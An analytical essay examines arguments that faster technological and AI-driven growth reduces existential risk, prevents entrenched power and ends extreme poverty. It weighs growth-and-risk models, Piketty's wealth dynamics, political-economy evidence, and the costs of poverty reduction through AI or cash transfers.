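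hazard rate = constant × A^α × speed^ζ × x^β

Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ−1). Without any policy response, doubling the speed therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 (by 29 per cent at 0.5) and raises it if ζ is above 1 (by 41 per cent at 1.5). Speed has no effect on total risk if ζ is exactly 1, as in Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each invention carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one.

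A value above 1 seems quite plausible for AI. Running two risky experiments at once may be worse than running them in sequence, because nobody can learn from the first before starting the second.

If transition risk is the only risk, a complete halt is the safest path, because there is no hazard when nobody invents anything. Under a slowdown, the dangerous inventions all still arrive eventually, and someone who means to play every round of Russian roulette gains nothing by resting between rounds. A pause in AI development therefore lowers this kind of risk only if ζ is above 1, or if people use the time to make the eventual invention safer. Most people who want a pause have the second reason in mind.

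Policy raises the value of ζ below which faster progress lowers total risk. Once people are already making sacrifices for safety, this threshold is 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. It rises because greater danger prompts the planner to do more about it, and in this model one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, since it costs the same however many laboratories might have a leak, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. The paper says that its model exaggerates how often safety measures can be shared, and that it is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

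The higher threshold also applies only after the sacrifices have begun. In the simulation they begin around 2049, so the threshold today would still be 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that it looks odd for people to do nothing about safety until a certain date, and note that a small change to the equation would remove this feature.

In reality, both kinds of risk exist together, which seems to have led to the more careful wording of December 2025. A passage from the revision, quoted by 2PM, covers the case where the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

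The safest growth rate depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is. Suppose, as a toy example, that ζ is 2, there is no policy response, and state risk and transition risk are each 0.1 per cent a year when technology grows by 2 per cent. Then the safest rate is 2 per cent. If state risk is only a quarter as large, the safest rate is 1 per cent, and if there is no state risk, it is zero. Growing faster than the safest rate adds to the risk in this example, so the paper does not support the lesson 2PM drew from it, that risk "is outrun" and that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to it.

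### Safety work that runs on its own clock

The result about speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate accelerates together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample. Suppose that the hazard rate is A × x, where x now stands for protective policies and tools that improve over time regardless of what happens to the rest of technology, and that x falls as (1 + t)^(−2).

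If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5). Summed over all time, the hazard rate is then finite, so humanity may survive. If technology accelerates to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5). The sum is then infinite, which makes catastrophe certain.

Some safety work does not speed up when research does. Treaties take years to negotiate, and legislatures do not pass laws faster because laboratories are publishing more papers. But technical work on safety might speed up along with everything else, particularly if AI does some of it. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how much of the necessary safety work can speed up in this way.

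The 2024 paper comes with three caveats. First, it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth makes people safer in its model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, so the paper does not support opposing such regulation on principle, a position it tentatively attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Second, the paper accepts that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that other plausible models would probably not favour acceleration. Third, it assumes that policy is optimal. If policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse. The paper maintains that the policy failure would have to be severe and long-lasting to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner, but it also cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing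 catastrophes even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

These concessions matter a good deal for AI. The model is about speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole, and the paper says outright that delaying particular technologies may be a good idea. It recommends well-targeted measures that reduce risk and do little to slow general progress. A pause limited to the most advanced AI systems might meet that standard, but a long pause would not if premise 1 is right.

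In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argued that the value of speeding up progress in general depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If humanity reached every future stage of progress a year sooner but still ended on a fixed date, people would get an extra year at the most advanced stage. If something that happens at a particular stage caused the end, the end would also come a year sooner, and they would gain nothing. Ord thought we know too little about which is true to be confident that progress in general is good, and that it may be better to try to influence which kinds of progress come first.

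The second possibility resembles transition risk with ζ at 1, where the danger is tied to a stage and moving faster only makes it arrive earlier. State risk does not fit neatly into either of his cases, because a quicker passage through the dangerous state makes the end less likely to come at all. So Ord's argument does not refute the model, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on the form the danger takes, which nobody has measured. Trammell seems to agree that the question is open. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research profile *Philip Trammell*, he is now studying how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe.

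### Is this really a time of perils?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a tension in the views of people who think existential risk is very high. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century for ever, humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value, and removing all the risk from the present century would add just one more. Preventing catastrophe is worth far more than that only if the danger is temporary.

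He calculated that cutting risk now is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is extremely safe. Suppose risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive that period, whatever anyone does now.

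The case for hurrying also depends on the hope that the danger will fade. If it never does, humanity will not survive in the long run at any ordinary speed of progress, and the sensible question is how long it has left. Stopping can then be better than continuing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy, because it moves people sooner from a level of technology with low risk to one where the risk is permanently higher.

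A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 essay, raised a similar worry that we may still be near the bottom of the curve, with most of the danger ahead. If humanity is going to cross the peak anyway, and the danger is state risk, the height of the peak is no reason to go slowly, but it may be a reason not to cross at all. Stopping where the hazard rate is 0.01 per cent a year gives civilisation an expected 10,000 years. Crossing a peak with a cumulative hazard of 3 gives it a 5 per cent chance of surviving for good. A longtermist would take the 5 per cent, but I doubt many other people would.

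Thorstad considered three reasons to expect the danger to pass. One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Carl Sagan hoped. Thorstad found this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that the argument needs. Another is that people will settle other planets, but that would do little in the near future against engineered diseases or misaligned AI, either of which could probably reach Mars. He thought the Kuznets curve was one of the best arguments available, and made several objections to the 2020 version of it:

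- It treats consumption as the source of danger. Most people who worry about existential risk worry about engineered pathogens and AI, which depend on what people know how to do and not on how much they buy.
- Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and some of those most worried about existential risk would prefer that nobody develop it yet.
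- It assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. But safety is a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others, and politicians facing an election have little reason to think about the distant future.

The 2024 version answers the first objection fairly well, because its hazard rate rises directly with technology and the curve still appears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe it is robust to Thorstad's criticism. That version does much less to answer the other two objections. Its model leaves out safety measures that create new dangers, and the third caveat is that everything depends on reasonably good policy. Climate change is not an encouraging precedent. Thorstad notes that it is widely accepted that growing wealth will not stop countries from doing irresponsible amounts of environmental damage, although it may well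 be enough to prevent the very worst warming.

Treating α and β as constants is a further problem, because better vaccines or well-functioning AI could make restraint far more effective than it is now, and some new weapon could make it far less so. Even a perfect estimate from the past century would not settle what happens in the next one. The model does establish that a time of perils can arise from ordinary economic motives, without a long list of special assumptions about future inventions. I think that is a real achievement, but it does not show that we are living in such a time.

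Thorstad also set aside, as too large for his paper, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period. Bostrom, for instance, has suggested that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every existential risk. Many of those who want transformative AI soon are counting on something like this, but would prefer that no single body had control.

### How dangerous is the present without AI?

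The danger of standing still depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe that would remain, and most published estimates do not measure that. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at one in six. All three estimates include risks from technologies that did not exist yet, AI among them.

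*High risk, low reward* reports that Ord put the risk for the century at one in 10,000 from natural causes, one in 1,000 from climate change and one in 10 from AI. If the risks are independent, all the risks other than AI add up to about 7 per cent, or a little under 0.08 per cent a year. That is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1 per cent in the simulation, which is therefore not a low estimate, since Ord is a well-known pessimist.

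Even 0.08 per cent is probably too high for a world in which all technological progress stopped. Much of Ord's non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics, and part of that risk depends on advances in biology that have yet to happen. A complete halt would prevent those advances, but during a pause in AI alone, biology would keep advancing and become more dangerous, or perhaps safer.

Apart from the figure for natural risks, these numbers are informed guesses, and someone could reasonably choose one ten times lower. At 0.01 per cent a year, a ten-year halt adds only about 0.1 percentage points to cumulative risk. Permanent stagnation would still end in catastrophe, but the chance of one would take about 7,000 years to reach 50 per cent. People who believe the lower figure can accept everything Trammell and Aschenbrenner say about permanent stagnation and still think there is plenty of time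 to be careful with AI.

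## What slow growth does to the distribution of power

A stagnant world might avoid catastrophe for thousands of years and still be a bad place to live if the same people always held power. According to Premise 3, slow growth entrenches the powerful in this way. Its supporters argue that old fortunes grow faster than a slow economy, that politics turns hostile when people can gain only at each other's expense, and that rulers who keep out new technology also keep out their rivals. Much of the evidence is about wealth or attitudes, which are only loosely connected to power. For example, a billionaire does not have unchecked control over anyone if a court can fine him and a parliament can tax him.

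### Old wealth in a slow economy

The French economist Thomas Piketty made the best-known argument about wealth in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). Suppose that a country adds a fraction s of its income to its wealth each year, and that its income grows at rate g. The ratio of wealth to income settles down once wealth is also growing at rate g, which happens when

wealth / income = s / g

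A country that saves 10 per cent of its income ends up with wealth worth about 3.3 years of income if its total income grows by 3 per cent a year, and ten years of income if it grows by 1 per cent. A shrinking population lowers this growth rate, just as a shortage of new ideas does.

Inheritance then matters more, because bequests become larger relative to what people can earn. If a fiftieth of all wealth passes to heirs each year, they receive 6.7 per cent of national income in the faster-growing country and 20 per cent in the slower one. Piketty's paper *On the long-run evolution of inheritance* put annual inheritances in France at 20 to 25 per cent of national income between 1820 and 1910, less than 5 per cent in 1950 and about 15 per cent by 2010. He thought they might return to their nineteenth-century level by 2050 under plausible assumptions.

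Slow growth also helps large fortunes keep their lead. Suppose a family earns 4 per cent a year on its fortune after tax and spends a quarter of that, so the fortune grows by 3 per cent a year. If the economy also grows by 3 per cent, the fortune stays the same size relative to national income. If the economy grows by only 1 per cent, the fortune becomes about seven times as large relative to national income within a century. Piketty and Zucman (2015), in *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run*, found that in a wide range of models wealth becomes more concentrated as the gap between the after-tax return on wealth and the economy's growth rate widens.

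The ratio of wealth to income changes slowly. If growth fell from 3 to 1 per cent tomorrow and the saving rate stayed at 10 per cent, the ratio would be about 6 after fifty years and 7.5 after a century. A ten-year pause in AI that cut growth from 2 to 1.5 per cent would raise it only from 5 to about 5.2. Piketty's relation is therefore a reason to worry about stagnation that lasts for generations, but it gives little reason to object to such a pause.

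### Does the relation hold?

Piketty's formula assumes that people keep adding the same share of their income to their wealth as growth slows. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental?*, thought this implausible. Buildings and machines wear out, so a country that owns more of them has to spend more on replacing them. Piketty's s is net saving, which excludes that spending. Suppose capital wears out at 5 per cent a year. To keep net saving at 10 per cent of income while growth fell from 3 to 1 per cent, the country would have to raise total saving from 23 to 40 per cent of output. As growth approached zero, total saving would have to approach 100 per cent, leaving nothing to consume.

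In the textbook model, total saving stays constant as a share of output, and net saving falls towards zero along with growth. In Krusell and Smith's example, total saving is 26 per cent of output, and halving growth from 3 to 1.5 per cent raises the ratio of wealth to income from 3.9 to 5. Piketty's formula would double it. Even with no growth, the ratio is only about 7. American data since 1950 fit the textbook model better than Piketty's formula, because net saving fell as growth slowed and was close to zero by the early 2010s. But the data cover only six decades in one country, and saving may have fallen for other reasons.

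The economist Brad DeLong complained in Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”* that an earlier version of their argument had capital wearing out at 10 per cent a year, which he considered absurdly fast. James Hamilton replied in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* that any positive depreciation rate leads to the same impossible conclusion. Hamilton is right about zero growth, but the depreciation rate matters a good deal when growth is slow but positive. If capital wears out at 2 per cent a year, an economy growing at 1 per cent needs total saving of only 25 per cent to meet Piketty's assumption, and plenty of countries save that much. Alvarez-Cuadrado (2019), in *Savings and growth in neoclassical growth models*, added that even people who plan their saving optimally need not save less when growth slows, because their response depends on how willing they are to shift consumption between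 years.

Wealth can also rise relative to income without becoming more concentrated. Krusell and Smith simulated an economy whose members differ in patience and luck at work, and cut its growth from about 2.8 per cent a year to zero. The richest 1 per cent owned about 21 per cent of the wealth at both growth rates, because the return on wealth fell along with growth. If slower growth cut the return on the family fortune described earlier from 4 to 2 per cent, the fortune would grow by about two thirds relative to national income over a century, instead of sevenfold.

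Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that the share of national income going to owners of capital in the G7 countries rose overall between 1948 and 2010 only because of housing. Housing's share rose from about 3 to 9 per cent of income, while the share going to other private-sector capital fell from 23 to 20 per cent. He attributed much of the rise in housing's share to scarcer land and more expensive building. Someone whose house has tripled in price has more money but no new control over anybody else, although homeowners who vote against new building protect their gains at the expense of people looking for a home.

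Rognlie also doubted that accumulating more capital would give its owners a larger share of income. As capital becomes more plentiful, each unit of it earns less. If wealth doubles relative to income and the return halves, the owners' share stays the same. He argued that the return, net of wear and tear, would probably fall by more than half, so their share would shrink. AI that could replace workers outright might change this, to the benefit of whoever owned the AI.

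Slow growth probably makes inheritance somewhat more important, but other influences can outweigh it. Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2015) noted that differences in family size, the wish to leave bequests and the generosity of public pensions could produce very different shares of inherited wealth.

### Politics when the pie stops growing

In an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, total income rises by 64 per cent in 25 years. A group whose share of that income falls from 50 to 40 per cent over the period still ends up 31 per cent richer. Without growth, the same fall in share leaves the group 20 per cent poorer, which gives it a strong reason to resist the change.

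In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued that growth encourages tolerance, democracy and generosity towards the poor, while stagnation discourages them. People judge how well they are doing partly by comparison with their own past and partly by comparison with others. When most of them are better off than they used to be, they care less about whether someone else is catching up. Friedman says explicitly that the gains have to reach most of the population for growth to have this effect.

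Friedman's evidence is largely historical. In the United States, hard times in the late nineteenth century coincided with hostility to immigrants, and the long boom after the Second World War coincided with the civil rights laws. The slowdown that followed the boom brought a revival of white supremacist movements. Friedman treats the 1930s as an exception, because the worst depression in American history produced the New Deal. Many Germans reacted to the same depression by voting for Hitler's party. A 2006 review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* found his evidence considerable but not all of it convincing. Because there are so few episodes, and all of them also involved wars and court rulings, it is hard to tell how much growth contributed.

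*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on one link in the argument, the belief that one group's gain is another's loss. The researchers surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023, asking whether this was true of ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

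Younger Americans score higher on the index than older ones, and they grew up after income growth had slowed sharply for the poorer half of the country. But a survey of one country cannot show whether their upbringing or their age is responsible. Chinoy and colleagues therefore used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries to place their views on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Among 91,029 respondents, those who had lived through faster growth in their first twenty years gave less zero-sum answers than others in the same country and survey, after adjusting for age and year of birth.

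The link is statistically clear but tiny. An extra 2 percentage points of growth every year for twenty years went with a fall of about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fifteenth of one step on the original ten-point scale. Comparing people within countries rules out fixed national differences, such as geography, so this is better evidence than Friedman's episodes. It still doesn't show that growth caused the fall, because a country's years of fast growth may also have been its years of peace or of expanding schools.

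Respondents to the American survey also reported how their families had moved up or down relative to others over several generations. Each step up a five-step ladder was associated with an index score about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Moving down made no clear difference. These results are weak evidence about stagnation because the ladder measures rank, and one family can climb it only by passing another, whether or not the economy is growing.

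Zero-sum thinking does not obviously help the powerful, either. Chinoy and colleagues found that people who think this way tend to want tighter immigration rules, but also more redistribution from rich to poor. If stagnation made voters think this way, it could increase support for redistribution as well as for limits on immigration.

Better-identified evidence about economic trouble and democracy points the other way. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone studied sub-Saharan Africa, where droughts reduce incomes for reasons unrelated to politics. Democratic institutions tended to improve after dry years. One explanation is that people have less to lose by protesting in a bad year, so governments have to offer them lasting concessions. The protesters' advantage is temporary, so the result may not apply to a century of stagnation, but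 it is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic trouble generally strengthens rulers.

### Why incumbents block new technology

New technology often destroys the value of what established firms own. New York's taxi medallions, the licences needed to run a yellow cab, sold for more than a million dollars in 2014 and lost most of their value within a few years because of ride-hailing apps. Owners in that position have good reason to lobby for restrictions on the new technology.

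A ruler may refuse an invention that would make the whole country richer, even though he could allow it and tax the proceeds. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that he may lose power as well as income if he allows a new technology, and that nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost power.

A hypothetical king has an income of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown. Railways would raise his income to 150, but they would also help his opponents organise, which would raise his chance of being overthrown to 50 per cent. His expected income is 90 without railways and 75 with them, so he refuses to build them. If a neighbour has railways and would probably conquer him if he had none, refusing carries a 60 per cent chance of losing the throne. His expected income without railways is then only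 40, less than the 75 he would expect with them, so he builds them.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that rulers are most likely to block change when they are entrenched but still afraid of being replaced. Rulers facing strong competition risk losing power if they fall behind. With almost no competition, a ruler has little to fear from progress, so a king will build railways even without a threat from abroad if they raise the chance of his overthrow only from 1 to 5 per cent.

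The main examples come from the nineteenth century. The rulers of Austria and Russia held back railways and factories because they feared revolution, while the British elite allowed industry to develop. Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War to more industrialised powers. This reading of the cases is persuasive and supported by a formal model, but it is not a statistical test, and the countries differed in many other ways.

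In this theory, entrenched power causes stagnation, so a poor and stagnant dictatorship is not evidence that stagnation produced the dictator. The theory still gives premise 3 some support, because a world without new technology would lack one of the main things that displaces incumbents. A deliberate halt to new technology would have the same effect, even without counting the powers governments would need to enforce it.

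### Growth that left the powerful in place

China is the most obvious counterexample to the idea that growth weakens those in power. Its economy grew by roughly 9 per cent a year for four decades after 1978 while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast under authoritarian governments, but both had become democracies by the mid-1990s. Because the outcomes differ, a general conclusion drawn from only one of these countries would be unreliable.

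Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Income and Democracy* (2008). Rich countries are more democratic than poor ones, but when they looked at changes within each country over time, they found that rising income did not make a country more democratic. They suggested that deeper historical differences had put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

Wealth can also become more concentrated in a growing economy. Piketty and Zucman estimate that the richest tenth of Europeans owned as much as 90 per cent of all wealth a century ago and own about 60 to 70 per cent now, although total wealth has returned most of the way to its old level relative to income. In the United States, wealth is almost as concentrated as it was in the early twentieth century. The American economy has generally grown faster than Europe's in recent decades, helped by a faster-growing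 population, so if growth rates alone determined concentration, it would have fallen further in the United States. Krusell and Smith expect education, globalisation, changes in financial markets and technology that favours skilled workers to matter much more for inequality than the growth rate does.

The historian Walter Scheidel has a bleaker explanation. He argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have almost always come from wars of mass mobilisation, violent revolutions, the collapse of states or deadly epidemics. In Japan, the top 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. Piketty and Zucman likewise argue that the world wars caused much of the twentieth century's fall and recovery in the ratio of wealth to income. The causes of these changes are easier to establish than the effects of slightly slower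 growth, because the changes were so large and sudden.

If Scheidel is right, peaceful growth is unlikely to break up great fortunes, but it may slow their return after something else does. Suppose a war reduces a country's wealth to two years of income, and the country then saves 10 per cent of its income each year, as in Piketty's formula. With no growth, wealth returns to five years of income after 30 years. With growth of 1 per cent, this takes about 47 years, and with growth of 3 per cent, wealth never exceeds 3.3 years of income. Fast growth after 1945 may have helped to preserve the equality that already existed.

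Scheidel writes about income and wealth, but power can become more concentrated even as these become more equal. The Russian and Chinese revolutions took the property of the rich and gave a single party nearly total control. People in a society with very unequal wealth can still be able to vote their government out.

The closest precedent for permanent stagnation is the world before industry, when incomes hardly grew for centuries. Small landed elites dominated most large societies, which is consistent with premise 3, but the people at the top changed fairly often. Imperial China's dynasties rarely lasted more than three centuries, and they usually fell to rebels or invaders. Stagnation seems to have preserved the hierarchy much better than it preserved any particular ruler. A regime that wanted to be permanent would need more than stagnation to protect it from rebels and foreign armies.

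## Whether ending poverty needs transformative AI

Premise 4 is that extreme poverty will not end soon without much faster growth. Supporters of AI often add that only AI could make growth fast enough. Recent figures support the premise for the poorest countries, but the claim about AI is much harder to defend. Many countries have escaped poverty without AI, and rich countries could already pay to end most of the poverty that remains.

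### Where poverty stands in 2026

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day. The Bank adjusts this poverty line for local prices, so someone living on it can buy roughly what $3 bought in the United States in 2021. The share of people below the line has not changed since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today.

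These counts are estimates and vary slightly. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year, probably from an earlier round of the same data. By a broader index, which includes measures such as sanitation, electricity and schooling, 1.2 billion people live in acute poverty. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports that this is 51.5 million more than a year earlier. But population growth explains much of the increase, and only 13 of the 108 countries had new data, so the rise is weak evidence that poor people's lives got worse.

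More than half of the people in extreme poverty live in nine economies. The World Bank expects 87 per cent of people in extreme poverty in 2030 to be in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict or weak government, or both.

Max Roser explained why progress has stalled in Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025). In 1990, 2.3 billion people were in extreme poverty, and most of the poorest lived in countries that were about to grow very fast. More than two thirds of people in both China and Indonesia were extremely poor then, compared with less than a tenth today. Most people who are still poor live in economies that have hardly grown for decades. Madagascar's output per person is about the same as it was in 1950. Its average income is below the poverty line, so sharing income equally would leave everyone in extreme poverty.

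Population growth makes poverty harder to end. In *Extreme Poverty* (2026), Mahler, writing for the World Bank, put it at nearly 2.5 per cent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and 0.5 per cent elsewhere. If a country's population grows by 2.5 per cent a year for twenty years while its poverty rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, it ends up with 31 per cent more poor people.

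Projections of the number of poor people depend on assumptions about growth. Roser reported a projection of 793 million in 2030, followed by a rise, based on official growth forecasts up to 2030 and the average growth rate of 2015 to 2024 for later years. The Bank's 2026 report used growth rates from 2010 to 2019 and projected that the number would be rising by 2030. Mahler calculated that if countries stay on their current paths, about 15 per cent of the world will be extremely poor by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. Roser stresses that such projections describe present trends and do not predict what will happen.

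### How fast incomes would have to grow

Small differences in growth greatly change how long people stay poor. The table shows how many years it takes to reach $3 a day if a person's income grows steadily.

| Growth in income per person | Starting from $2 a day | Starting from $1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 41 years | 110 years |
| 1.8% a year | 23 years | 62 years |
| 5% a year | 8 years | 23 years |
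| 10% a year | 4 years | 12 years |
| 20% a year | 2 years | 6 years |

The second row is roughly where Sub-Saharan Africa is now. The World Bank (2026) forecast that its economy would grow by 4.3 per cent in 2026, or about 1.8 per cent per person if the population grows by 2.5 per cent. This regional average is too hopeful for many poor people, because the poorest countries have done worse and poor people's incomes may grow more slowly than their country's. The World Bank's *For poorest economies next 25 years could prove decisive* (2024) found practically no growth in income per person in today's poor countries over the previous 15 years.

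Other countries have grown much faster. Income per person grew by about 8 per cent a year in China in the four decades after 1978, and about 7 per cent in South Korea from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s. At those rates, someone on $2 a day reaches $3 in five or six years. Neither needed AI, and neither had to invent much at first, because both could copy machines and methods that richer countries already used.

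This weakens the link between premise 1 and poverty. If ideas are getting harder to find, growth slows in the countries that already use the best technology. Madagascar could grow quickly for decades by adopting existing technology, even if nobody invented anything new. Stagnant rich countries would probably buy fewer of its exports, which would hurt, but Madagascar could still catch up.

Poverty has also fallen outside Asia. Roser lists Ghana, Cameroon and Cape Verde among the countries where the share of people in extreme poverty has declined. On the broader UN index, 33 countries have halved their poverty rates in the past 15 years, six of them in Sub-Saharan Africa.

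But such successes are easy to pick out in hindsight, and growth like South Korea's is rare. The World Bank expects only six of today's low-income countries to reach middle-income status by 2050 unless growth improves. Mahler found 43 countries that are not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10 per cent by then. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption, and seven, including Sudan, Haiti and Afghanistan, have all three. Poverty also makes war and corruption more likely, so this overlap does not prove which causes which, but it suggests that a lack of advanced technology is not their main obstacle.

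### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most ambitious account of what AI could do for the developing world. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although he also wrote that most people underestimate both the risks and the benefits of AI. He described a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economies grow by 20 per cent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop.

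The few countries that have kept up such a pace for several years are mostly small ones that had just struck oil, such as Guyana. Amodei thought that pace would bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within five to ten years. At 20 per cent a year, going from about $2,000 to about $13,000 takes slightly more than ten years, or nearly twelve once population growth is counted.

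His argument about economic decisions starts from East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 per cent a year after governments got a few important policies right, such as promoting exports. AI advisers might help other governments do as well or better. But bad policy often has little to do with bad advice. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, described earlier, a ruler may block growth because it would help his opponents, even if he understands the economics. Similarly, a minister who takes bribes for import licences has a reason to keep the licensing system even if he knows it harms the country.

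The argument about technology is stronger, because it depends less on good government. Mobile phones spread quickly across Africa because people wanted to buy them, and Amodei hopes that better energy, transport and building materials would spread similarly. He is most optimistic about health. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than drugs that people need every time they fall ill, and healthier people can work and learn more. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving.

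He also admitted that many existing treatments don't yet reach everyone who needs them. Bed nets are cheap and require no new science, but some families still don't have them. A better invention helps only if it is easier to deliver than the current ones or gets more funding.

Amodei was less confident about growth in poor countries than about AI's ability to invent things, and he did not expect the dream scenario to happen by default. The obstacles he named were corruption, weak institutions, people's suspicion of new treatments, and governments' reluctance to hand economic policy to AI. He also worried that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised, since much of East Asia escaped poverty through factory work.

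In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which focuses on the dangers, Amodei warned of rapid job losses and an unprecedented concentration of wealth, and called for governments to respond to both. These warnings are compatible with his earlier hopes for growth, but they make it less safe to assume that growth would benefit poor people.

### What it would cost to end poverty with cash

Giving people enough money can also lift them out of extreme poverty. Doing this for everyone would cost far more than the poverty gap (the total amount by which people fall short of the extreme poverty line), because no government knows exactly what each household lives on.

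Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, therefore estimated the cost using only the kind of information that governments really have. A survey measures living standards for a small sample, typically between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For everyone else, officials can see only characteristics that help to predict how poor a household is. In the slides for the paper, Sahoo and colleagues set out the problem as choosing a payment rule t that solves

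minimise the average of L(Y + t(X)), with average t(X) ≤ B and t(X) ≥ 0

Here Y is what a household lives on, X is what officials can observe about it, B is the budget per person, and L measures how bad it is to be left at a given standard of living. Payments can vary with X, but households with the same X must receive the same amount.

Suppose half the families with a certain kind of house live on $2 per person a day and the other half live on $4, and officials cannot tell them apart. Lifting the poor half to a poverty line of $3 means paying everyone $1 a day. This costs twice the poverty gap, because half the money goes to people who were already above the line.

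Sahoo and colleagues used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate that targeted payments could cut the poverty rate there from 12 to 1 per cent for $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the poverty gap, so with perfect information about household incomes the same reduction would cost about $31 billion. A universal basic income, which pays everybody the same, would cost roughly $900 billion. Extrapolated to the whole world, the targeted scheme would cost about 0.3 per cent of world output, or $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

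The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its weakest step is extrapolation, because the other half of the world's poor may be harder to find and pay, particularly in countries at war. Paul Niehaus, a co-author, called transfers on this scale an "enormous logistical undertaking" in *The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty*, but did not think they would be impossibly hard. He co-founded GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, so he has both experience of the work and a stake in the answer.

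Another worry is that the extra cash would just push up prices. Egger, Niehaus and colleagues tested this in Kenya (*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, 2022). About 10,500 poor households received around $1,000 each, and local prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. But villages can buy goods from the rest of the country, so prices might rise more if a whole country received transfers at once.

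The payments would also have to continue, at $318 billion a year. Unless the recipients' own earnings grew, many would fall back into poverty when the money stopped. If Mahler's projection for 2050 is right, the annual cost would rise with the number of poor people. Cash can keep people out of extreme poverty for as long as somebody pays, but a country needs growth to stop depending on donors.

### Falling aid

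Rich countries gave a little over $210 billion in official aid in 2024, for all purposes. A worldwide transfer scheme would cost about one and a half times that much. If donors met the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income, they would raise roughly another $240 billion, about three quarters of the scheme's cost.

Aid grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024, returning to their 2015 level, according to the UN Statistics Division. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

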